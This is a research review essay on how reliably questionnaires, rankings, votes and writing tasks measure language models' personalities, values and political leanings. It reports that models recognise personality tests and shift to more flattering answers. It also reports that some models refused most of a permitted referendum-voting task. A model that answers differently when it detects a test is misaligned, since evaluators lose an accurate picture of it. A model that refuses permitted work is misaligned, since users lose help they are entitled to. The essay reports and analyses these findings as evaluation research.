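An assistant could score high on admirable traits because of how it behaves or because of how it answers tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations by varying how many Big Five questions a model saw. The number of questions doesn't change the trait, but a longer list is easier to recognize as a personality test. According to Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, the models identified the survey after a handful of questions, and their answers became more flattering. The effect appeared in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 and was larger in newer models, according to the introduction to *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*.

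Those models are now several generations old, but the design still matters for interpreting other studies. Kirgis and Plisiecki and colleagues send each item in a separate request, which removes the cue that Salecha and colleagues manipulated, whereas showing a model all 57 PVQ portraits at once provides it. Separate requests may be less effective now, because a recent model could recognize a famous item even when it appears alone.

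Psychologists also measure social desirability directly, with lie scales that ask about small faults nearly everyone has. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports consistently high lie scores for GPT-4o on the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. But a published sample of real people scored even higher than the Spanish respondents GPT-4o simulated, so the scores aren't evidence of an unusually strong bias. Lie scales are also hard to interpret when a model answers as itself, because a model that denies ever having taken someone else's property is telling the truth.

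Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine later models: three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five traits. It filled in the questionnaire once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the effect is

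$$d=\frac{\text{average change in score}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

with the sign set so that a positive number means a change for the better.

On an ordinary seven-point scale, all 45 combinations of model and trait moved significantly in the desirable direction. Okada and colleagues then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs, and the model had to say which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. The two statements concerned different traits but were about equally desirable. If $u$ is how well a statement fits the person and $s$ is how good it makes the person look, the answer depends on

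$$(u_R+s_R)-(u_L+s_L)$$

for the right and left statements. When $s_R$ and $s_L$ are equal, they cancel, and only the fit remains. The largest mismatch in any pair was 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of desirability.

With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 effects were still significant. The other 41 may not be zero, because with 50 invented people and a correction for multiple tests, an effect of nearly half a standard deviation could miss significance. The pairs recovered the intended personalities somewhat less well than the ordinary scale did, but they also yielded half as many answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models tested, supplied the desirability ratings, which Okada and colleagues compared with human norms.

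This experiment measures how far a model can improve its image on request, so it doesn't show how much models do this when nobody asks. Under honest instructions, the models' answers on the ordinary scale matched the invented personalities well, including the unattractive ones. These models can therefore choose undesirable answers, and their flattering default profiles must have a more specific cause, such as how they answer when the prompt gives them no other character to play.

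### The order and labels of the options

A model can also choose an option because of its position or label. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey in the United States, to 43 models. The questions are factual, such as whether a person has health insurance. The study measures a preference for the letter A on a question with $k$ options as

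$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{A})-\frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter A when the answers appear in every possible order. A model that attends only to content should have no bias, because each answer appears next to A equally often. All the models had a substantial one, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models had it about as strongly as base models. Merely reversing "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

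Averaging over the orders removes this bias, but the averaged answers often contain little other information. Suppose a question has two options and a model gives A a probability of 0.8 whatever the question. Each answer then gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5. The base models' averages were close to an even split on nearly every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from one question to the next, but they were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Post-training tended to bring the answers closer to the census only among models above 70 billion parameters.

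Both stages of this result affect claims about similarity. With the options in their printed order, two models that favour A will agree with each other regardless of the options' content. After the order is randomized, two models that don't respond to the content will also agree, because both divide their answers almost evenly. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group of people has the most evenly divided opinions, and the study found that this accounts for much of the apparent match between models and particular demographic groups.

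The order of the options still affects newer models' answers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the MFQ to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used the models' written answers instead of probabilities and counted how many stayed the same when they changed the prompt.

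When the items were reworded without changing their meaning, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the options to run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of items on the sexism inventory, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% on the racism scale. The inventory normally has six options, so random choice would leave about 17% of answers unchanged. The measure is strict, since it counts a move from 5 to 4 as much as a move from 5 to 1, but most models fell well short of the perfect consistency expected when the meaning stays the same.

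Position also affects choices between two policies. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used choices that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had made between pairs of policy proposals. Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models chose between the same pairs in the role of each person, given only the person's age, sex and, in some conditions, place on a numbered left–right scale.

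With the models' randomness set to zero, swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of choices. The figure would be 100% for a model that always chose the first proposal and 0% for one that ignored position. The direction of the bias varied by model family. In the French and Brazilian data, Gemma and Qwen favoured the first proposal, while Ministral favoured the second. Keeping the proposals in a fixed order can therefore create differences between developers' models as easily as similarities.

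The researchers also found that their prompt for Qwen3-32B gave a Chilean's political position as a number from 1 to 10 without saying which end was left. Labelling the ends changed 28.1% of the Chilean choices, 22.4% of the Brazilian and 20.5% of the French. They then compared how strongly each proposal divided left from right among the simulated people and among the real ones. In Chile, adding the labels raised the correlation between the two from −0.44 to 0.41. Without the labels, the model had partly reversed the left-right divisions over the proposals, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a bias about Chilean politics.

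### Forced answers on the Political Compass

The Political Compass test has no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's four answers. Models gave substantively different answers when not forced, and their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how the propositions were worded. The answers changed again in open-ended writing. The study is a strong objection to treating one test result as a model's politics, but it tested models from early 2024 or earlier.

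Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models, four each from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model and each assigned role, they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order, and repeated them at three levels of numerical precision. This is a much harder test of stability than Sakhawat and colleagues' ten near-synonymous lead-ins, under which model identity explained nearly all the variance.

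First they recovered the test's hidden scoring key. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitted a linear model to 322 of the results. The model predicted the scores of the other 50 almost perfectly. According to this key, 18 propositions count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. Random answers average to the centre, but a single random set typically lands about 2.0 points from it on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A single run that places a language model slightly left of centre is therefore not evidence that the model leans left.

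In the key, agreement counts as right-wing on nine of the economic propositions and as left-wing on the other nine, so a model that gives the same answer to all of them scores zero on the economic axis. Acquiescence therefore can't explain the economic half of the left-libertarian lean. The social propositions split 12 to 31, so giving the same answer to all of them moves a model more than four points from the centre.

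The direction of that movement is less clear. Debevc and colleagues report that always choosing "strongly disagree" gives (0.0, +4.36), on the authoritarian side. But when they told models to accept each statement's premise, which made the models more willing to agree, the social scores of all 12 variants tested moved towards authoritarianism. That implies that constant disagreement should give a negative social score, on the libertarian side. If the correct score is −4.36, it is close to the average of −4.3 for the 26 models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study. Reluctance to agree with strong statements could then produce the social half of the lean by itself.

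Another measure in the study tests this possibility. For each model, Debevc and colleagues calculated the share of propositions on which its most likely answer was left-wing or libertarian. On the social axis, they calculated this share separately for propositions where agreement is libertarian and those where it is authoritarian, then averaged the two. A model that always disagrees scores 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, which is also the score for random answers.

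| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The larger models lean left and libertarian even on this measure, so a habit of agreeing, disagreeing or favouring a position doesn't fully explain the lean. The lean is also milder than it looks when plotted as a point on the compass. Gemma 3 27B gives left-wing answers to about 13 of the 18 economic propositions and right-wing answers to the other five.

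The two columns of the table correlate at 0.97, so after standardization one component explains more than 98% of their variance. This component would count as a dominant factor running from centre to left-libertarian, but it closely follows model size. Larger models are also more consistent at taking the opposite side when instructed to. When asked to play an authoritarian right-winger, Gemma 3 27B chose the requested direction on 77% of economic and 81% of social propositions, while the 1B model stayed at 50% on both. Much of the component may therefore be the ability to respond to a proposition at all, which is the quantity $q$ in the discussion of base models.

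When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly" agree or disagree on 21% of economic propositions, down from 61%, but the share of answers pointing left fell from 71% to just 64%. The instruction moved the model towards the centre of the compass mostly by making its answers milder.

Debevc and colleagues also let the models write a free answer in English before choosing an option. Compared with the direct method, average scores moved 0.65 points further left and 0.72 further towards libertarianism, though the intervals for both include zero. The differences were larger when Qwen models reasoned at length first, at 1.91 and 1.54 points. The comparison rests on only 12 matching prompts per model, and the models still had to pick one of four answers. Still, the results give no sign that forcing an immediate answer creates the lean, and the effect of writing first confirms Röttger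 and colleagues' point that the method changes the result.

### Consistent answers and valid tests

A test can give consistent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Jung and colleagues therefore checked whether models' scores on different tests were related in the same way as people's. In people, sexism and racism scores tend to rise together, as do scores for authority and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection). Hostile sexism tends to fall as concern for fairness rises. Across the models, the corresponding rank correlations were 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37, which Jung and colleagues count as support for the tests.

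This support is weak. With 17 independent respondents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and many of these models are related, so they are not independent. Social desirability would also produce correlations with the same signs, because a model that readily rejects offensive statements will score low on both sexism and racism. The correlations could therefore be another effect of a general answering habit.

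The second check compared the scores with the models' behaviour in three tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral foundation the advice supported. If the tests worked, models with higher scores would show more of the corresponding behaviour.

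Questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behavior in the tasks for sexism and racism, and at best weakly positively for the moral foundations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters described female candidates with many words like "warm" and "generous". A direct statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger the caution that post-training instils, while a request for a letter does not. The tasks have limits too, since praising a woman's warmth is different from believing that women seek power over men. Still, a low score on the inventory can't replace checking the letters.

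Jung and colleagues decided against factor analysis because it needs a meaningful sample of individuals, and nobody has established what would count as one for language models. Their objection applies to every factor analysis of models in this field, including those that use better questionnaires.

### Ranking statements instead of rating them

If rating scales hide differences by letting a model approve of everything, a test that limits approval should reveal them. In a Q-sort, each respondent sorts a set of statements into columns of fixed size. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements that cover Schwartz's values and had 35 people sort them into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). The columns hold 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements, so only eight can be at the top. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek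 and Qwen families listed all 140 statements in order of priority, and a program divided each list into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two randomness settings.

A forced distribution removes acquiescence and the ceiling, because every completed sort has the same average and the same spread. The average is zero and the squared scores always sum to 640, so the correlation between two sorts $s$ and $s'$ is simply

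$$r=\frac{\sum_i s_i s'_i}{640}$$

However, the sort doesn't measure how much a respondent cares overall. A respondent who finds all 140 statements vital can produce the same sort as one who finds them all trivial.

The models differed greatly in how well they reproduced their own rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs correlated at 0.98 or above, while GPT-5.1's correlated at about 0.47. At a correlation of 0.47, a statement's positions in two runs typically differ by about 2.2 columns, compared with 3.0 for two unrelated sorts. Qwen3-8B gave the same ranking every time, even when sampling was made more random. Perfect agreement on the order of 140 statements is suspicious in a small model. Qwen3-8B could have copied the statement numbers in sequence, and comparing its rankings with the order in the prompt would show whether it did.

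The researchers found three main viewpoints among the 35 people, the most common of which puts empathy and protection from harm first. They correlated each model's average ranking with each viewpoint and kept the highest correlation. Across models, the median of these was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.33, far below the 0.99 between the average model and the average American in Huang and colleagues' scenarios. Noise between runs isn't the main reason for the low correlations, since an average of ten runs is fairly reliable even for GPT-5.1.

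Zheng and colleagues' main measure of human likeness is harder to use. It compares the directions in which a model's ten rankings vary with the differences between the three human viewpoints. Models score up to 0.37 on one version, where 1 is a perfect match. But the method rotates one map to fit the other as closely as possible, and a rough calculation suggests that random maps of this size would score about 0.1. Several models, including all three Gemini models, score near that level. The measure also covers only variation between runs of the same model, so it can't show how models differ from one another.

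The wording of the prompt casts more doubt on the rankings. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings, each taken over three runs, correlated at only 0.10 with randomness set to zero and 0.30 at the higher setting. Given how well GPT-5.1's runs agree with one another, these averages should correlate at about 0.74 if the wording made no difference, so the paraphrase changed the ranking itself. The check covers only GPT-5.1, the least consistent of the twelve models, but it suggests that some differences between models come from how each handles a long, unfamiliar task.

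Shorter forced choices give clearer evidence that ratings hide differences between models. According to Okada and colleagues, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rating scales with forced choices on the Big Five and found that forced choices separated models better and depended less on the randomness setting. The statements in each pair weren't closely matched for desirability, so some of the separation may reflect how strongly each model favours the more desirable one.

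But limiting how much models can approve of doesn't always make their answers diverge. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's study, each simulated person had to choose one of two proposals, yet the simulated people varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real ones in the main comparisons. The models had almost no information about each person, which limits how much their choices could vary. Huang and colleagues' advice scenarios, which also forced a choice, are a better test of similarity between different developers' models, and the models' value profiles still agreed almost perfectly. Some of that agreement may reflect what counts as good advice rather than values, but a ceiling on the rating scale can't explain it.

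## Whether the answers predict decisions and open-ended writing

The ratings, rankings and forced choices above all come from tests that researchers wrote to measure values. People mostly use models for other things, such as drafting an article or thinking through a decision. If questionnaire answers reflect something general about models, models with similar answers should also make similar decisions and write similar things, and models that lean left on a political test should lean left in what they recommend and write.

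### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referenda

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a voting advice application and real ballots. He first put the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire to 72 models in German, then compared the 66 that answered enough questions with 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The members' parties, from left to right, are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, The Centre, the FDP and the Swiss People's Party.

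Two principal components explain 66.8% of the variance in the politicians' answers. On the plane these components define, all 66 models fall in a small area left of the parliament's average, closest to the Green Liberals and The Centre. On the first component, the models vary less than the members of four of the six parties do. Neither the developer's country nor the model's openness had a detectable effect. Because the plane is based on differences between politicians, it can show that the models are similar and share a lean, but not whether they have a dominant factor of their own. Two models could differ in a way that doesn't divide Swiss politicians and still have the same position on the plane.

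Barmettler also compared the answers directly, using one leading model from each of 19 families. For two respondents with answers $a_q$ and $b_q$, where "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, agreement is

$$A=100\left(1-\frac{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q (a_q-b_q)^2}{100^2}\right)$$

Agreement averages 92.3% between models and 88.6% between politicians of the same party. On the answer scale, the typical gap is about 28 points between models and 34 between politicians of the same party, so the models are more alike than the politicians, but not nearly identical.

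Squaring the gaps also gives higher scores to pairs that answer mildly. Two models that answered only "rather yes" or "rather no" would score 92.5% even if they took opposite sides on 30% of the questions. Two politicians who answered only "yes" or "no" would score 88% if they took opposite sides on 12%. Counting how often each pair takes the same side would show how much of the models' lead remains without this effect.

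For the second test, nine leading models voted on 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. The main prompt contained the title, date and summary from the government's official booklet, in German, and an instruction to reply yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

On Smartvote, the models agree less with parties further to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77 between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it. On the referenda, the average correlation is +0.34. The models agree with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda. The correlation rose for all eight models, which gives the lowest p-value this test can produce with eight models (0.008).

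Barmettler acknowledges that he can't fully separate a change in behaviour from the effect of the answer scale, which changed from four options to two. The change of scale probably isn't the main cause of the contrast with the referenda. The Smartvote formula slightly favours centrist parties, whose members give milder answers, so correcting it should make the contrast larger.

Memorization is a more serious problem. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result of 47 of the 48 referenda, and another model matched 46. The prompts identify each referendum by title and date, and the training data probably included many of the results. A model that repeats every result agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and parties in the middle of a divided parliament tend to win most often. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that memorized results couldn't explain the shift because they don't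 determine which party a model agrees with. He found no significant drop in matches for referenda held after a model's release, but there were only eight of these for Llama 4 Maverick and Cohere's Command A.

Two other models look centrist because they reject nearly everything. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 referenda and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones, which Barmettler interprets as aversion to change. Left-wing parties recommend voting for change more often, so a model that nearly always votes no will disagree with them whatever its politics. Half of the eight models may therefore have moved to the centre for reasons largely unrelated to centrist views.

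Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a policy has concrete drawbacks. But Smartvote questions can be concrete too. One proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, which the main referendum prompts left out. Researchers could test this explanation against others by rewriting the 48 proposals as Smartvote questions, with four answer options and no titles or dates.

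### Whether one test predicts the other

Models can keep the same left-to-right order on a new test even if their shared lean disappears. Barmettler checked for this by correlating the eight models' Smartvote positions with how much more they agreed with the Social Democrats than with the Swiss People's Party on the referenda. The rank correlation is −0.25 ($p=0.55$). With only eight models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.81 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship as well as with none. The models' Smartvote positions are also close together, which makes any link harder to detect.

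The votes do show that models can be alike on one test and far apart on the next. Llama voted yes on about 31 of the German ballots and Grok on 3, so they must have disagreed on at least 28 of the 48. The language of the ballot matters too, as the share of yes votes shows:

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
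| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh ballots, so its 82% is based on about 28 votes. Even so, Mistral and Llama have no single voting record that a questionnaire could predict. GPT-5.4 and Claude are much more consistent, which could reflect either stable judgement or good memory of the results.

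### Political texts

Writing is a harder test of similarity than voting, because a model can support an issue, oppose it, present both sides or avoid it. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 political issues and 1,000 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots into prompts such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue. Eight models from late 2024 each wrote five texts per prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight, also sorted all the texts into six categories: wholly in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, wholly against and refusal.

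For each issue, Röttger and colleagues compared two models' shares of these categories, $P$ and $Q$, by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares that don't overlap. The least similar pair of models averaged only 0.02 when the issues were worded neutrally. These models are close, but less so than a reader might assume from 0.02, because the divergence grows slowly at first. For example, it is also about 0.02 when one model supports an issue in 60% of its texts and another supports it in about 43%.

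The lean also appears in these texts. The researchers had data on American voters for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of those issues. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues were the ones that matched, so the size of the gap may not apply to American politics in general.

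*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 proposals, 97 of them from Swedish voting advice applications, with 77 writing requests and three framings. Six current models wrote 148,302 texts in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and people have not yet finished checking its labels.

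The researchers averaged each model's neutrally framed texts on a proposal into a position from −2 (wholly against) to +2 (wholly in favour), then correlated the models' positions across proposals. They also counted the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category.

| Model | Average correlation with the other models | Proposals with mostly neutral texts | Proposals with texts mostly wholly in favour |
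|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 11 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 43 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.786 | 22 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 9 | 50 |

The averages imply a correlation of 0.85 among the five models other than Grok. GPT supports and opposes mostly the same proposals as the other four but takes a side less often. Grok takes sides often but differs in which proposals it supports, particularly on migration, crime and gender. These two differences look separate, although six models are too few for a useful PCA.

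### The lean in the Swedish texts

All six models are numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party. But the average distances to the eight parties are all between 1.45 and 1.92, and no difference between parties is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The headline of Dagens PS's *Forskare*, a Swedish news report on the study, calls the chatbots Centre Party supporters, but the figures don't support that either.

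The distance measure isn't well suited to finding a lean. If $p_i$ is a party's position on proposal $i$, coded as ±1 or ±2, a model that writes only neutral texts has an average distance from that party of

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |0-p_i|=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i|$$

A neutral model's distance from a party depends only on how strongly the party states its positions, so the model will seem closest to the party that states them most mildly. A model like GPT, whose texts are mostly neutral, will get similar results.

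The wording of the prompts causes another problem. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals under the neutral framing, although the list includes both lower taxes and a new wealth tax. Bruinsma and colleagues give an example of a neutral prompt that requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that simply does as it is told will argue in favour. The effect resembles acquiescence on a questionnaire, and two proposals that point in opposite directions show how large it can be:

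| | Other five models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | +0.827 | −0.459 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +0.789 | +1.922 |
| Support for both proposals (average) | +0.81 | +0.73 |
| Progressive lean (half the difference) | +0.02 | −1.19 |

When the two proposals on legal gender are scored as a pair with one reversed item, Grok leans clearly conservative and the other five models have almost no lean. This is only one pair, and the proposals aren't exact opposites, but researchers could do the same calculation for other issues by adding a reversed version of each proposal.

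Grok's conservative texts also don't match its questionnaire results. In the political tests, Grok 4 gave some of the most progressive answers on culture. The Swedish study used a later version, so the difference could come from the model or the task. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Dagens PS that Elon Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own views.

Agreement with the prompt is less likely to affect the IssueBench results, because its neutral prompts name a subject, such as "capitalism", rather than a proposal. This may partly explain why the American lean is clearer than the Swedish one. Bruinsma and colleagues instead suggest that political context matters, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States and a text that sounds Democratic to Americans may be unremarkable to Swedes. The studies also tested different models, so comparing their results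 doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

### Values and decisions in role-play

Models with similar values can still make different decisions. In Khetan and Khetan's role-play scenarios, the judges also scored each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Seven of the eight models have similar profiles, with scores of 14.2 to 16.0 for egalitarianism and 13.6 to 15.7 for collective responsibility. The eighth, Grok, scores 7.5 and 8.2 on these two traits. All eight score low on deference to authority.

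The seven similar models differ most in moral certainty, which ranges from 10.0 for Claude to 14.7 for DeepSeek. This trait has more to do with how firmly a model takes a position than with which position it takes. Across the seven models, it has a correlation of about −0.74 with nuanced pragmatism, the tendency to weigh competing considerations. The exact scores may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different sets of overall results for the same models. Grok's average is −7.8 in one and −17.8 in the other.

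The scenarios also pressed the models to take a position. Their average commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 on direct political questions to 4.5 in the role-play, but their average political score moved by only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. The pressure therefore did not reveal political views different from those in the models' first responses.

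Models with nearly the same traits still disagreed on particular policies. GPT supported a $25 minimum wage and Claude opposed it, although their egalitarianism scores were 15.8 and 15.9. Not all the shared decisions were left-wing. Every model allowed a speaker with extreme views to give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Khetan and Khetan summarize decisions on only five topics, but these show that a high egalitarianism score doesn't determine which economic policies a model supports.

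### Preferences between outcomes

Another approach replaces political positions with preferences between states of the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They put each pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order to cancel position bias. They then looked for one set of utilities, numbers for how much a model favours each outcome, that would explain its choices:

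$$z_{ab}=\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}},\qquad P(a\text{ over }b)=\Phi(z_{ab})$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the average utility of outcome $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of that utility, and $\Phi$ converts $z_{ab}$ into the probability that the model chooses $a$ over $b$. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability that the model chooses the one with higher utility is 84%. The method needs only about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, and the fitted utilities can be tested on pairs not used in the fit.

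For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0% of those choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that chose at random. Across models, the fit had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems.

Later studies also found that models' preferences are coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used new items and again found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences.

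Coherence means that a model agrees with itself, so it doesn't imply that models agree with one another. Mazeika and colleagues make that second claim too. As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes their argument, utilities converge across model families as well as becoming more coherent with scale. But better coherence alone can make models look more alike. If two models' true utilities correlate at $r$, and $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the reliabilities of the measured utilities (the shares of their variance that aren't noise), the observed correlation is about

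$$r_{\text{obs}}=r\sqrt{R_aR_b}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 for every pair of models. Two small models with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at 0.45, and two large ones with reliabilities of 0.95 at 0.86. Plotting these correlations against capability would show strong convergence, even though the true preferences were equally similar at every level of capability. Dividing the observed correlations by the reliability term would show how much convergence remains after correcting for reliability.

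The choice of outcomes also matters. The list includes both receiving $5,000 and receiving a ceramic coffee mug, and almost any competent respondent will prefer the money. Agreement on such pairs is about as uninformative as agreement that cruelty is bad. Pairs on which people disagree, such as whether AIs should own property, are more informative.

These are still stated preferences, because the model receives neither the parrot nor the money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and reports a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* has models choose between real tasks, and cites other work in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that a model's deployment setting changes how it ranks countries, which makes it harder to treat one ranking as a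 fixed property of the model.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of coherence. It takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and writes seven versions of each, steadily strengthening the property that makes the outcome worth choosing. A respondent who prefers an outcome because of that property should favour the stronger versions more. A model that has only learned which kinds of outcome usually sound better could fail this test even if a utility function fits its choices well.

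### Similar wording and similar values

Models give similar responses even to requests unrelated to politics or preferences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended prompts to 25 models and found an average similarity between models' responses of 71% to 82%. These percentages measure similarity between numerical representations of the texts' meaning, not the share of words or opinions in common. Some similarity is inevitable when two writers respond to the same prompt, but according to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' responses are much more homogeneous than people's.

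This is good evidence of homogeneity in writing but weak evidence about values. Essays for and against a wealth tax will share a subject, much of their vocabulary and perhaps their structure, so they can score as similar even though they disagree. Two models can also take the same side in very different prose. In the Swedish study, each model argued against a proposal at least 97% of the time when told to, and in favour at least 83% of the time when told to, so one model can write on both sides in the same style.

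Similar wording could still point to a common cause, since models that learned their phrasing from the same web pages or from each other's outputs could have learned opinions along with it. Researchers could test this directly on the Swedish texts by measuring how similar each pair of models is in wording and in stance on each proposal, then checking whether the pairs that write most alike also agree most. A firm answer would need more models, because the current six form only 15 pairs.

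### What carries over to other tasks

The similarity between models carries over from questionnaires to other tasks better than the direction of their lean does. Models from different developers gave nearly the same mix of advice on the Reddit scenarios, took similar stances in IssueBench and, except for Grok, supported much the same proposals in Swedish. The main exception is the Swiss ballots, where the largest disagreements come from models that accept or reject most proposals regardless of content.

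The lean carries over to American political issues and to the values that models express in role-play, but not clearly to Swiss referenda or Swedish texts. The last two results don't rule out a lean, because a tendency to vote no or memorized outcomes could hide it in the referendum votes, and a tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes could hide it in the texts.

There is no good evidence yet that differences between models on questionnaires carry over to their decisions or open-ended writing. A dominant factor in questionnaire answers would be much more interesting if it also predicted which models write or decide differently. The best candidate so far for a difference that carries over is readiness to take a side, which separates GPT from the other models in Swedish and Claude from DeepSeek in role-play. But even that may depend on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 usually argued only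 the left-leaning side in the Washington Post's test, while GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 Swedish proposals. Testing this properly would require several dozen models from separate families, each with a questionnaire profile and a set of texts on the same issues, worded in both directions.
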